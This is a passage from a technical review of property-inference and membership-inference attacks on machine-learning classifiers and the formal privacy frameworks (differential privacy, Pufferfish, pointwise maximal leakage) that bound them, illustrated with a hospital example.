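| Bone Age, female patients | 90.0 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| Bone Age, younger patients | 95.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 66.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv, average links | 50.0 | 50.0 | 99.9 | 87.4 |

One leaked record would give at most 65% accuracy on any of the ratio questions. The Threshold Test reached that level only on the X-rays. The KL Divergence Attack exceeded 65% on everything except wavy hair, and it beat the white-box meta-classifier in ten of the twelve rows. Looser experimental controls don't seem to explain the improvement, since the follow-up also kept the attacker's and trainer's data separate and ran all four attacks in the same set-up.

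The Texas rows are the closest thing in either study to the hospital example. The models predicted which of 20 surgical procedures a patient had, and the attacker tried to infer the makeup of the patient population. Suri and colleagues' table shows their new KL Divergence Attack reaching 78% to 89% accuracy on all three properties. Yet they write in their discussion that Texas-100X shows virtually no inference risk, which is true only of the other three attacks, none of which got above 51%. The table is more reliable because it gives specific measurements and because they write elsewhere that the new attack found meaningful leakage on every dataset. An accuracy of 89.3% corresponds to a published n_leaked of 2.0 and an exact sample equivalent of fifteen patient records.

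In the photographs, Suri and colleagues found no steady trend in how much a model leaked about a property as the correlation between that property and the model's task increased. The correlation ranged from about 0 for wavy hair to 0.42 for high cheekbones. The KL Divergence Attack's mean accuracy over ten pairs of ratios was lowest at zero correlation (62%), highest at 0.28 (86%), and 77% at 0.42. Swapping the task and the property in the X-ray data, which leaves the correlation unchanged, raised the attack's mean accuracy from 94.5% to 99.8%.

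### Why a low score sets no ceiling

On the share of women in Texas-100X, the white-box meta-classifier scored exactly 50%, no better than guessing, while the KL Divergence Attack was right 89.3% of the time. Anyone who has a model's parameters can also run the model and use the KL Divergence Attack, so the parameters did contain information about the patients' sex that the meta-classifier failed to extract. Suri and colleagues think this kind of meta-classifier struggles because there are so many parameters to learn from.

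For wavy hair, the white-box attack reached 92% on a model trained to detect open mouths, while the best black-box attack reached only 56.8%. The black-box results alone could have led researchers to conclude that the model learns nothing about hair. It is still unknown whether the model's predictions contain more information about hair than the KL Divergence Attack could find.

In 2022, Suri and Evans described their attacks as giving a lower limit on what an attacker can do, and warned that a small n_leaked doesn't mean no attacker could tell the distributions apart. Readers can easily miss this when a table reports a model's "leakage" as 0.2 records. For two ratios, the formula is also only a lower bound, which makes the published number even lower.

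The newer scores are lower limits too. With five shadow models per candidate, the KL Divergence Attack had a mean accuracy of 73.0% on the share of women in Census19. Accuracy rose to 82.5% with fifty models and 89.7% with 400. For race, it barely rose, from 83.7% with fifty models to 84.7% with 400. When accuracy levels off like this, more shadow models won't help this attack much, but a different attack might still do better.

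An upper limit on leakage would need a proof that covers every possible attack. The only limit we have without further work is that a model can reveal no more than its training set does. The 3,200 records behind a census model are more than enough to tell 50% women from 20% with near certainty, so this limit rules out nothing of practical interest.

### Attacks since 2023

Later research has mostly reported results in other units. According to the survey *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2025), research since Suri and Evans has focused on strengthening the attacks by adding poisoned records to the training data. Neither Virginia study let the attacker do this, so the results aren't directly comparable.

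Attacks without poisoning have also improved. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined property inference with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. The amount of alteration needed can depend on the make-up of the training data, which gives the attacker an extra clue. Adding this clue raised the accuracy of a black-box attack from 89% to 96% on an image classifier trained on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small pictures.

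In June 2026, Naidu still used Suri and Evans's game but measured attacks by a gap in accuracy. The gap was about 15% on a recent census income dataset before any defence. Huang and colleagues report errors in percentage points for their medical language models. They tested three target models, whereas Suri and Evans trained a thousand per distribution.

Nobody appears to have published new n_leaked scores for the original datasets in 2025 or 2026, so the 2023 study's results are still the latest on this scale.

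## How much knowledge of the distribution does an attacker need?

The attackers in the two Virginia studies had thousands of records from the same population as the trainer's, usually knew what kind of model the trainer had used, and could see the model's confidence scores. A real rival hospital would probably have fewer records, know less about the model, and have less access to its outputs. Its attack would then do worse, even though the classifier contained the same information.

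### Reference samples and leaked records

Reference samples are different from leaked records. Reference samples are records that the rival already holds when it starts, perhaps from its own wards, and they measure its prior knowledge. Leaked records come from the hospital's own training population. They are the unit of n_leaked, which measures how much the model revealed.

For example, suppose the hospital publishes a very simple "model", the average height of its 3,200 patients. Men average 176 cm and women 162 cm, with a standard deviation of 7 cm within each sex. The published figure will be very close to 169 cm if half the patients are women, and to 173.2 cm if 20% are. The rival doesn't know the averages for men and women, so it estimates them from its own files. It then calculates the average height for a population with 35% women, halfway between the two candidates, and checks whether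 the hospital's figure is above or below this cut-off.

With *m* women and *m* men on file, the cut-off has a standard error of

$$7\sqrt{\frac{0.35^2+0.65^2}{m}} \approx \frac{5.2}{\sqrt m}\ \text{cm},$$

and the hospital's figure is about 2.1 cm from where the cut-off should be. With one patient of each sex, the rival is right 66% of the time. With ten of each it is right 90% of the time, and with a hundred of each almost always.

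The hospital published the same kind of figure in all three cases, but an attack that is right 90% of the time is equivalent to 16 leaked records by exact calculation, and one that is right 66% of the time is equivalent to between one and two. So an attack's score partly reflects the attacker's files. Those files alone would leave the rival at 50%, however many it had, because the share of women among its own patients has no bearing on the share at the hospital. Leaked records, by contrast, would help even if the hospital had published nothing.

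### Knowing less about how the hospital trained its model

Suri and colleagues removed some of the attacker's other advantages one at a time. They tested their KL Divergence Attack, which compares the target model's predictions with those of shadow models. The percentages below are mean accuracies for distinguishing a 50% proportion of women from ten other proportions.

| What the attacker lacks | Data | With it | Without it |
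|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow models of similar complexity to the target | Census19 | 86.9 | 72.7 |
| Shadow models with the target's own architecture | CelebA | 85.3 | 71.0 |
| Confidence scores | Census19 | 82.5 | 77.3 |
| Confidence scores | CelebA | 85.3 | 77.8 |
| Computing power (400 shadow models per ratio, or 5) | Census19 | 89.7 | 73.0 |

A single leaked record would average 65% over the same ten pairs, so all of these weakened attacks still did better than that.

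The first row covers all sixteen combinations of target and shadow model among random forests, linear models, and neural networks with two and three layers. "Similar complexity" is a loose match that includes a random forest attacking a linear model, or one neural network attacking the other. Most of the drop came from attackers who used the simpler models against neural networks. They averaged 63%, while attackers who used neural networks against the simpler models averaged 82%. A rival that didn't know which type of model the hospital used could therefore train three-layer networks and average at least 80.8% against any of the four. Linear shadow models reached only about 56% against neural networks, which is worse than an attacker could do with one leaked record.

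In the CelebA experiment, the trainer built its image models from scratch, while the attacker built on FaceNet, an existing face-recognition network. The attacker's shadow models were also less accurate at their ordinary task, at about 82% instead of 92%. Some of the drop in attack accuracy from 85.3% to 71.0% may therefore come from poor shadow models rather than the mismatch itself. On the hand X-rays, the equivalent change only lowered attack accuracy from 96.7% to 91.2%.

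When the target model returned only labels, the attacker treated each label as a prediction made with 99% confidence. Having only labels made the attack less accurate, but the attacker could recover some of the loss by querying ten slightly altered copies of each record and averaging the answers. This raised accuracy on Census19 from 77.3% to 80.5%.

The number of shadow models an attacker can train depends more on computing power than on knowledge. The attacker draws every shadow training set from the same pool of records, so 400 shadow models contain no more information about patients than the pool does. None of these comparisons tested a smaller pool or one from a different population, so evidence on either has to come from related attacks.

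### What reference records can do without a model

Statisticians have used imputation since the 1970s to fill in missing survey answers from people's other answers. An attribute inference attacker does the same thing but also uses the trained model. Imputation therefore shows how well the attacker could do with its reference records alone.

Jayaraman and Evans made this comparison in 2022. Their imputer was a neural network trained on the reference records alone. In their Texas hospital experiment, the model added almost nothing for an attacker with 5,000 records, but it doubled the success rate of an attacker with 50. The case in between gives a sort of exchange rate. With 500 records, 39 of the 100 patients that the imputer rated most likely to be Hispanic really were. A white-box attack raised this to 62 by also using the ten neurons whose activity best tracked Hispanic ethnicity. That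 is what imputation alone achieved with 5,000 records, so the model had replaced roughly 4,500 of them. (The 62 is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 8 across five runs.)

The reference records in that experiment came from the training distribution, so each one both showed what Hispanic patients' records look like and leaked information about the hospitals' mix of patients. The figure of 4,500 is therefore similar in meaning to n_leaked, but it comes from running the attack with and without the model rather than from inverting a bound.

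Black-box access helped much less. Used alone, it was no better than picking patients at random, and combining it with imputation gave gains mostly within the noise.

I would not read too much into the largest gaps, because the imputer was sometimes poor.

Hispanic patients made up about 28% of the candidates, so choosing 100 at random would have been more accurate than imputation with 50 records, which was right 24% of the time. On the census data, where the attacker was looking for Asian respondents, imputation was right 55% of the time with 50 records but only 25% of the time with 500. An attacker with 500 records can ignore 450 of them, so the extra records can't make its best attack less accurate. With a better imputer, access to the model would have added less.

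The choice of baseline can greatly change a result. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) describes an attack whose precision beat the baseline by 22% when the baseline used only how common each value was, but by 3% when the baseline was built from held-out records. *DeSIA* (2025) calls this the "imputation issue" and notes that some recent work runs attacks both with and without the model. *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026) extends the point to synthetic data released in place of real records, where ordinary imputation software trained on the synthetic data already works as an attack.

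### Records from the wrong population

A large reference set doesn't help much if it is unrepresentative. When Jayaraman and Evans took 5,000 records from the 266 Texas hospitals with the fewest patients, where about 20% of patients were Hispanic, imputation performance fell from 62% to 44%. It did not fall when they took 5,000 records from the seven largest hospitals, where 30% of patients were Hispanic.

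The height example shows why more data can't fix this. Suppose the rival's patients are 2.1 cm taller than the hospital's patients of the same sex. With unlimited records, the rival's cut-off settles at 173.2 cm, which is exactly the hospital's figure if 20% of its patients are women. The rival is then always right when the true share is 50% but right only half the time when it is 20%, so its overall accuracy can't exceed 75%.

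Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, base their reply to Jayaraman and Evans on this problem. They call imputation "ideal" if the reference data match the training data and "practical" if they don't, and argue that a real outsider can only do the practical kind. In one experiment on Adult, an older census dataset, 52% of the training records had the sensitive value. When only 10% or 20% of the reference records had it, imputation did worse than two black-box attacks at every size they tried, from 100 records to 5,000.

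Both attacks need the person's other details and the correct answer to the model's task. The attacker gets the model's prediction for each possible value of the missing field. CSMIA picks a value according to which predictions are correct and how confident the model is. LOMIA uses only the predicted labels. It collects the people for whom exactly one value gives the correct answer, and trains a classifier on them to guess the missing value for everyone else. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses.

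| Method | Adult | Census19 | Texas-100X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal imputation | 74.5 | 65.4 | 59.3 |
| Practical imputation | 65.1 | 63.0 | 51.6 |
| CSMIA | 70.0 | 62.6 | 61.0 |
| LOMIA | 70.6 | 61.2 | 61.5 |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that practical imputation is likely to do worse than attacks on the model. That holds for Adult and Texas-100X, but on Census19 even mismatched imputation did slightly better than both attacks. The model also matters much more for some people than it does on average. When each method targeted the 10% of Census19 records it ranked as most exposed, the two attacks were right about 73% of the time and ideal imputation 67%.

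They recommend practical imputation as the baseline for attacks and ideal imputation as a further benchmark. Reporting both makes sense, but the practical score depends heavily on how large a mismatch the researchers introduce into the data. For example, an attacker who assumes 10% when the true figure is 52% might have avoided the error by checking a published statistic.

### When a hundred records are enough

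*Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning* varied the size of the attacker's dataset. In its setting, several parties train a model together and exchange gradients, the numbers that indicate how to adjust the model after it processes a batch of data. In one test on the Adult data, each batch held the records of 16 people of the same sex, with the sex column removed, and the attacker had to infer their sex from the gradient.

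With only 100 reference records, the attack scored 0.92, where guessing scores 0.5. This means it would correctly rank a batch of women and a batch of men 92% of the time. With 1,000 records and gradients from many rounds of training, it scored 0.99.

So few records were probably enough for two reasons. First, the attacker knew the model's current parameters, so it could compute gradients for its own batches without training shadow models. Second, the question was easy, because the candidate ratios were effectively 0 and 1 and a single leaked record that included the person's sex would have answered it. In a harder test, the attacker had to place the share of women in a batch of 128 people into one of six bands. With 1,000 reference records and many rounds, it scored 0.88 on the same data. On speech recordings, where it had to infer the share of speakers of one sex, it scored 0.76.

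A small reference set also limited how much the attacker gained from more access. With 100 records, an attacker who saw ten rounds of gradients did no better than one who saw five. In the researchers' explanation, gradients become small and hard to read as training finishes, so an attacker with few records misreads them, and its errors add up over the rounds.

### When the attacker needs more data than the trainer

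The attackers who searched for Hispanic patients or read gradients had far fewer records than the trainer. For membership inference, however, Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* that an attacker can sometimes need far more records than the trainer has.

The "model" is again a published average, but now each patient's record is a list of *d* measurements. The records follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how much the measurements vary and which ones rise and fall together. The hospital averages the records of *n* patients and adds noise:

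$$\hat\mu = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n X_i + \rho Z, \qquad Z\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma).$$

Here *n* is the size of the training set, and ρ is the size of the added noise relative to the natural variation between patients. With ρ = 0.1, the noise alone makes the average about as imprecise as an average over 100 patients, since 1/ρ² = 100.

The attacker gets the published average, one patient's record *X* and *m* reference samples from the same population. It succeeds if it answers "member" for at least 51% of members and at most 49% of non-members, which is barely better than guessing.

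An attacker who knows μ and Σ exactly can use the score

$$(X-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\hat\mu-\mu).$$

It measures how far the patient and the published average depart from μ in the same direction, after Σ⁻¹ has put all directions on the same scale. A member's own record makes up 1/*n* of the average, which raises the expected score from 0 to *d/n*. The score also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{d(1/n+\rho^2)}$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

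$$\frac{d/n}{\sqrt{d(1/n+\rho^2)}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n+n^2\rho^2}}.$$

So even a fully informed attacker needs about $n+n^2\rho^2$ measurements per patient. With far fewer, nobody can succeed.

Haghifam and colleagues proved that an attacker who doesn't know μ and Σ also needs on the order of $n+n^2\rho^2$ reference samples, even with more measurements per patient. That many reference samples is also enough, up to a constant factor, when there are just enough measurements for the fully informed attacker.

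The difficulty comes from directions in which patients vary enormously. A direction is a combination of measurements, such as a set of blood values that rise and fall together. A patient and the published average may both happen to be high in such a direction, and this chance resemblance hides the tiny trace that a member leaves in the average. An attacker who knows about the direction can reduce this effect by scaling the direction down.

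The proof uses populations with *k* such directions, placed at random. Each reference sample can reveal at most one new direction, so an attacker with fewer than *k* samples misses some. The few missed directions then dominate the score, almost as if each patient had only that many measurements. The attacker can't rely on the directions it has found, because there are too few of them until *m* approaches $n+n^2\rho^2$.

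Everything changes if the attacker already knows Σ and only has to estimate μ. Estimating μ from *m* samples adds one more source of noise, and the condition for success becomes

$$d \gtrsim n^2\left(\frac1n+\rho^2+\frac1m\right).$$

The new term stops mattering once 1/*m* is no larger than the other two terms combined, which takes about min(*n*, 1/ρ²) samples. Dwork and colleagues had already shown that this many samples suffice, and Haghifam and colleagues proved that an attacker can't succeed with substantially fewer.

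Take a training set of 10,000 patients and ρ = 0.1, and ignore constant factors. An attacker who doesn't know the covariance needs

$$10{,}000 + 10{,}000^2\times 0.1^2 = 1{,}010{,}000$$

reference samples, about a hundred times as many as the hospital used. One who knows the covariance needs min(10,000, 100) = 100. Adding more noise makes the attack more expensive for the first attacker and cheaper for the second, who then doesn't need to know μ so precisely.

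### What this means for privacy audits

Organisations often audit a model's privacy by running membership attacks on it themselves. These attacks typically use about *n* or 2*n* reference records to train shadow models, which only help to set the score threshold for classifying a record as a member. The score itself is computed without using the distribution. A small multiple of *n* records is about as good as perfect knowledge of the distribution for setting the threshold, so more data would hardly change the attack's result.

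In the mean-estimation problem, however, the best score depends on Σ, and an attacker can use much more data to learn Σ. An audit might therefore find little leakage even though an attacker with a very large public dataset and a better score could succeed. Haghifam and colleagues say that existing audits may underestimate the risk for this reason.

The proof does not show that this happens with neural networks. A network's parameters are not a noisy average of its training records, so one can't use the formula to calculate how many reference samples an attacker needs from the size of a classifier's training set. Real data may also lack the extreme hidden directions that the proof relies on. Even for averages, the theorem rules out only a single attack that works on every population and every noise-adding method of a given accuracy. The noise in the proof matches each population's covariance,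 so the theorem leaves open whether any one fixed method is this hard to attack.

The constants are also very loose, and Haghifam and colleagues did not try to optimise them. The worked-out version of the proof assumes that $n+n^2\rho^2$ is at least 10¹⁹, and rules out only attackers with fewer than about $6\times10^{-6}(n+n^2\rho^2)$ samples. The example with 10,000 patients is far too small for this version to apply.

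The theorem also doesn't carry over directly to distribution inference, where any sample from the training distribution would count as a leaked record.

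## Which other formal frameworks represent the attacker's knowledge?

The results so far measure how well particular attacks do. A hospital deciding whether to release its classifier would also want to know about attacks that nobody has tried yet. Several formal frameworks set a condition on the release and prove that it limits every attacker. Each framework depends on an assumption about what the attacker believes beforehand. Differential privacy allows any belief, Pufferfish and its relatives use a list of possible beliefs, and the others assume a single prior distribution.

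### Differential privacy allows any belief

A randomized algorithm *A* satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every two datasets *x* and *x′* that differ in one person's record and every set *S* of outputs,

$$\Pr[A(x)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(x')\in S].$$

The only randomness here comes from the algorithm, so the definition does not refer to where the data came from. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε to a count is enough to satisfy the definition, because one patient changes the count by at most one. If the hospital publishes the number of women among its 3,200 training records with ε = 0.1, the noise has a scale of 10 and the published count is typically off by about 14.

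Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, made precise the common claim that this protects patients whatever the attacker knows. Their attacker starts with any prior belief about the whole dataset and updates it on seeing the output. They compare the updated belief with the one the attacker would have reached if the hospital had replaced one patient's record with a blank. For every prior, every output and every patient, the total variation distance between the two beliefs is at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1$, or about 0.105 in this case. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives similar results for later variants of the definition, again without assuming that records are independent.

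The guarantee doesn't limit how much the attacker's beliefs can change. If half the patients are women, the published count will be close to 1,600, and if 20% are, it will be close to 640. The error is about 14, so the rival can be practically certain which is true. The rival would have been just as certain with any one patient's record blanked out, so the guarantee holds in full even though the rival learns the ratio.

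The original paper on differential privacy, by Dwork and colleagues, compared beliefs before and after the release, but only for an attacker who already knew every record except one. That attacker can count the women without the release. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) argues more generally that, without extra assumptions of this kind, one can't separate what an attacker learns about a person from what they learn about the population.

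Extending the definition to cover ratios weakens its guarantee, because a ratio depends on many records. If one changed record alters probabilities by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, then *k* changed records alter them by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Shifting a training set from 50% to 20% female means changing 960 records, so with ε = 0.1 the allowed factor is $e^{96}$, which gives no protection. Reducing that factor to $e^{0.1}$ would require noise with a scale of 9,600, three times the number of patients.

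### Pufferfish works from a list of beliefs

Kifer and Machanavajjhala's Pufferfish framework makes the data owner write down three things: a set of secrets, the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, and a set Θ of distributions that might have produced the data. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) describes each distribution θ in Θ as a belief that an attacker may hold. A mechanism *M* satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy if, for every listed pair $(s_i,s_j)$, every θ that gives both secrets some probability, and every set *T* of outputs,

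$$\Pr[M(X)\in T\mid s_i,\theta] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X)\in T\mid s_j,\theta].$$

This time the dataset *X* is random too. In the hospital example, the two secrets are "50% of the population is female" and "20% of the population is female". Each θ describes what women's and men's records look like and how probable each secret is. *M* is the procedure that trains and releases the classifier.

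Under this condition, no output can multiply the rival's odds by more than $e^{\varepsilon}$. A rival that starts at even odds can therefore be right with probability at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

One leaked record gives 65% accuracy, so a guarantee with ε = 0.62 would ensure that no attack on the classifier is more accurate than guessing from one leaked record. *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* (2025) interprets the same condition as a limit on statistical tests. With ε = 0.62, a rival that wrongly accuses only 5% of half-female hospitals can correctly accuse at most 9.3% of the hospitals that are 20% female.

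An attack's measured accuracy also gives a lower bound on ε. On the census data, Suri and colleagues' KL Divergence Attack distinguished 50% women from 20% women with 89.8% accuracy, so their training procedure can't satisfy the condition for that pair with any ε below about log(0.898/0.102) = 2.2.

Differential privacy is the special case of Pufferfish privacy in which Θ contains every distribution and each secret is a complete dataset, as *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) explains. Because each secret specifies every record, the attacker's beliefs about the records no longer matter.

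A drawback of Pufferfish is that the combined guarantee for several releases can be weaker than the sum of their separate guarantees. Two differentially private releases with ε = 0.1 together satisfy the definition with ε = 0.2. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where Pufferfish fails badly here. In the hospital version, the hospital publishes two patient files, the first half female and the second 20% female. One is its real data and the other is a fake drawn from the assumed distribution. If Θ contains only that distribution, the pair looks the same whichever file is real, so the rival learns nothing about the ratio and ε is zero. But if the hospital repeats the procedure, the real file appears again and the fake one changes, so the rival learns the ratio and every patient's record.

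Bai and colleagues prove that Pufferfish guarantees add up reliably when mechanisms are combined only if the mechanisms also satisfy inequalities like those of differential privacy. They show how to turn differentially private mechanisms into Pufferfish mechanisms whose guarantees do add up, by calculating which ε in one framework corresponds to a given ε in the other.

### Hiding a ratio

Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, applied Pufferfish to properties of whole datasets. They distinguish two cases:

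- In dataset attribute privacy, the secret is a property of the records themselves, such as the 487 women in a sample of a thousand. A hospital might not mind people knowing how common a disease is but want to hide how many of its own patients have it.
- In distributional attribute privacy, the secret is a parameter of the population, such as the 50% behind those 487 women. This is the version that fits distribution inference.

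For the distributional version, the owner has to specify a joint distribution for the parameters of all the attributes. Chen and Ohrimenko (2022), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, ask for less. They take a definition by Kawamoto and Murakami, distribution privacy, and apply it to entire datasets. The owner lists pairs of distributions, and for each pair $(\theta_i,\theta_j)$ the mechanism must satisfy

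$$\Pr[M(X)\in T\mid \theta_i] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X)\in T\mid \theta_j].$$

If the pair is the 50% and 20% populations, this guarantee covers exactly the choice the attacker faces in Suri and Evans's game.

One of Chen and Ohrimenko's mechanisms adds Laplace noise with scale Δ/ε to a published figure, where Δ is the largest difference in the figure's expected value between the two distributions of any pair. It requires the figure to vary in the same way under both distributions, apart from a shift. The average height of the hospital's patients nearly meets this requirement. It is about 169 cm for the half-female population and 173.2 cm for the other, with chance variation of less than 0.2 cm in both cases. With Δ = 4.2 cm and ε = 0.62, the noise has a scale of 6.8 cm. The best attack is then right about 63% of the time, slightly below the guaranteed limit of 65%.

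Hiding the ratio takes far more noise than hiding one patient. If recorded heights span at most 100 cm, replacing one patient changes the average by at most 0.03 cm, so differential privacy at the same ε needs a noise scale of only 0.05 cm, less than a hundredth of the scale needed to hide the ratio. Protecting all 3,200 patients as one group would take a scale of about 160 cm.

The amount of noise also depends on how many attacker beliefs the owner allows for. Zhang and colleagues work through a case equivalent to a hospital with four patients that wants to publish how many were readmitted but hide how many are women.

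| Assumed chance of readmission, for either sex | Scale of the Laplace noise |
|---|---|
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 1/ε |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 2/ε |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 4/ε |

The last row is what differential privacy would need to protect all four patients as a group, so Pufferfish has no advantage here for a hospital that doesn't rule anything out.

Chen and Ohrimenko tested their mechanisms on census data. They released five statistics about groups of 100 people, including average age and the number of women, and an attacker tried to tell whether 45% or 55% of the group had high incomes. Without protection, the attacker was right 75% of the time. Matching that accuracy would take about 45 leaked records, whereas the n_leaked formula gives 1.4. With ε = 0.1, the attacker's accuracy fell to nearly 50%.

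The protected statistics can't have been much use, though. Even at ε = 0.2, which requires less noise, the combined error across the five statistics was between 70 and 177, and no count in the release could exceed 100. Group differential privacy gave an error of about 7,400. At ε = 1, the best of the new mechanisms reduced the error to 13.

### Guessing within a tolerance

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, object that it is unclear how a data owner should choose a pair of candidate distributions. They add that hiding which of two whole distributions is the true one may take more noise than hiding a single statistic. For example, if the two populations differ in age as well as sex, an owner who only wants to hide the share of women would have to hide the age difference too.

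In their framework, the attacker has a prior over the possible distributions and tries to guess the secret *g* to within a tolerance *t*. The measure of privacy is the success rate of the best possible attacker,

$$\Pi = \max_{\hat g}\ \Pr\big[\,|\hat g - g|\le t\,\big],$$

so a lower value is better for the hospital.

Suppose the share of women is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and the rival wants to guess it to within five percentage points. A blind guess is right 10% of the time. The hospital can protect the share by rounding it to the middle of a 20-point band, so that it publishes 30% for any true share between 20% and 40%. The rival then knows the band, but a guess covers only 10 of the band's 20 points, so Π is 0.5.

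Rounding adds no randomness, unlike the noise in differential privacy. The published share is off by at most ten points, and Lin and colleagues' lower bound implies that any mechanism with Π at or below 0.5 must sometimes be off by more than five. The worst error from rounding in this example is therefore at most twice the unavoidable error. In their own case studies, the error was usually within a factor of three of the unavoidable error.

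Π includes successes the attacker could have achieved by guessing without the release. If the rival already knows that the share is between 40% and 60%, a blind guess of 50% succeeds half the time, and Π is 0.5 before the hospital publishes anything. To see how much the release added, one has to compare Π with the blind guess's success rate.

### The factor by which one output helps

Pointwise maximal leakage has this comparison built in. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, imagine an attacker who sees one particular output *y* and then tries to guess something about the secret *X*. They divide the attacker's expected gain after seeing *y* by its expected gain beforehand, and take the largest value of this ratio over every goal the attacker might have. They prove that the logarithm of the result is simply

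$$\ell(X\to y) = \log\max_x \frac{\Pr[X=x\mid y]}{\Pr[X=x]}.$$

Let *X* be the hospital's ratio, either 50% or 20% women, and let *y* be the sex of one leaked patient. If the rival considers both ratios equally likely, the patient is a woman with probability 0.35. If the patient is a woman, the probability of "50%" rises from 0.5 to 0.25/0.35 = 0.71, a factor of 1.43. If the patient is a man, the probability of "20%" rises from 0.5 to 0.4/0.65 = 0.62, a factor of 1.23. The table repeats the calculation for a rival that initially gives "50%" a probability of 0.9, perhaps after reading the annual report.

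| Leaked record | Even odds | 90% sure of "50%" |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1.43 | 1.06 |
| Man | 1.23 | 1.51 |

So background knowledge can make the same record leak less or more, which Saeidian and colleagues also prove in general. The measure is 1.51 even though one record doesn't change this rival's success rate, because it also covers other goals. For example, someone who profits only if they bet on 20% and the share really is 20% would see their chances rise from 10% to 15%.

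The largest possible factor is one divided by the prior probability of the least likely secret, so it is 2 at even odds and 10 for the rival that is 90% sure. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) stresses that this dependence on the prior is a basic difference from differential privacy.

An older measure, maximal leakage, averages over outputs. Both Saeidian and colleagues and *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* (2025) warn that an average can hide rare but very revealing outputs. Accuracy has the same weakness. Suppose one training run in a hundred produces a classifier that reveals the ratio completely, and the other 99 reveal nothing. The best attack is then right 50.5% of the time, and its n_leaked is about 0.0002. Pointwise maximal leakage gives the revealing classifier a factor of 2, the maximum, which is more informative for a hospital about to release that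 classifier.

### Reconstructing a missing record

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022), consider an attacker who knows every training record except one and tries to reconstruct the missing record *Z* from the model. The attacker's beliefs about *Z* are a prior π. A training procedure is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, whatever the known records are, no attack *R* on the released model θ gets within an error of η with probability above γ:

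$$\Pr\big[\text{error}(Z,R(\theta))\le \eta\big]\le\gamma.$$

The baseline, κ, is the success rate of the best guess that ignores the model. Balle and colleagues prove that if the training procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy, then it satisfies this condition with

$$\gamma=\kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}.$$

The protection a given ε provides therefore depends on what the rival doesn't know. If it doesn't know one patient's diagnosis and a thousand diagnoses are equally likely, κ is 0.001. Even with ε = 3, which is usually considered weak, the rival succeeds at most 2% of the time. If it doesn't know only the patient's sex and both are equally likely, κ is 0.5 and the formula gives a value above 1, so there is no guarantee.

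A guarantee against reconstruction can imply differential privacy when it must hold for many priors. Balle and colleagues show that a procedure must satisfy a version of differential privacy if it protects strongly enough against exact reconstruction under every prior that divides its probability in a certain proportion between two possible records.

Salem and colleagues distinguish this worst case, taken over all possible sets of known records, from a milder version that averages over those sets. Neither version helps with distribution inference, because an attacker who knows 3,199 of the 3,200 records already knows the share of women. But the same structure applies if the unknown is the share of women instead of a record, and γ then becomes a limit on Lin and colleagues' Π.

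### When the prior is wrong or the records are related

An attacker with a wrong prior does no better than one with the right prior, so Balle and colleagues recommend designing defences against an attacker who knows π exactly. Their own attack didn't need an accurate prior to reconstruct images from the CIFAR-10 collection. It worked about as well when the attacker practised on missing images from a different collection, CIFAR-100, as when the attacker practised on missing images from CIFAR-10.

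A data owner with a wrong prior is worse off. Suppose the hospital assumes a thousand equally likely diagnoses, but 30% of its patients have the same one. Then κ is 0.3, and the rival can succeed 30% of the time without the model, despite the supposed limit of 2%.

Small errors do less damage in the height example. If the two populations' averages really differ by 5.2 cm instead of 4.2, the same noise gives ε = 0.77, and the limit on the rival's accuracy rises from 65% to 68%. More generally, Chen and Ohrimenko prove that if the assumed distributions are wrong by a factor of at most $e^{\lambda}$ in any probability, ε grows by at most 2λ. In recent work, Bai and colleagues study how to keep their conversion from differential privacy valid when the assumed distributions are wrong, and *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* considers owners who have to estimate the prior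 from data.

Related records cause a different problem for differential privacy. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2025) repeats an example in which Bob has a sensitive attribute with a value from 1 to *k*, and the number of cancer patients in the data is 10,000 times that value. A count of cancer patients with noise of scale 10 satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.1, but anyone who knows about the connection can divide the noisy count by 10,000 and round the result to get Bob's value.

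For independent records, ε-differential privacy is equivalent to keeping the pointwise maximal leakage of every record at or below ε. Saeidian and colleagues prove that this equivalence fails for related records, where some differentially private mechanisms leak almost as much about a record as publishing it would.

Bai and colleagues give a less artificial example, an infectious disease. Deleting one patient's record doesn't remove the evidence about that patient, because the people they infected are still in the data. Only a dataset with nobody in it would be a risk-free comparison, but a release that looked the same with an empty dataset would be useless. *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* argues similarly that, in social networks, hiding whether one relationship is present gives little protection when the attacker knows rules that reveal the answer.

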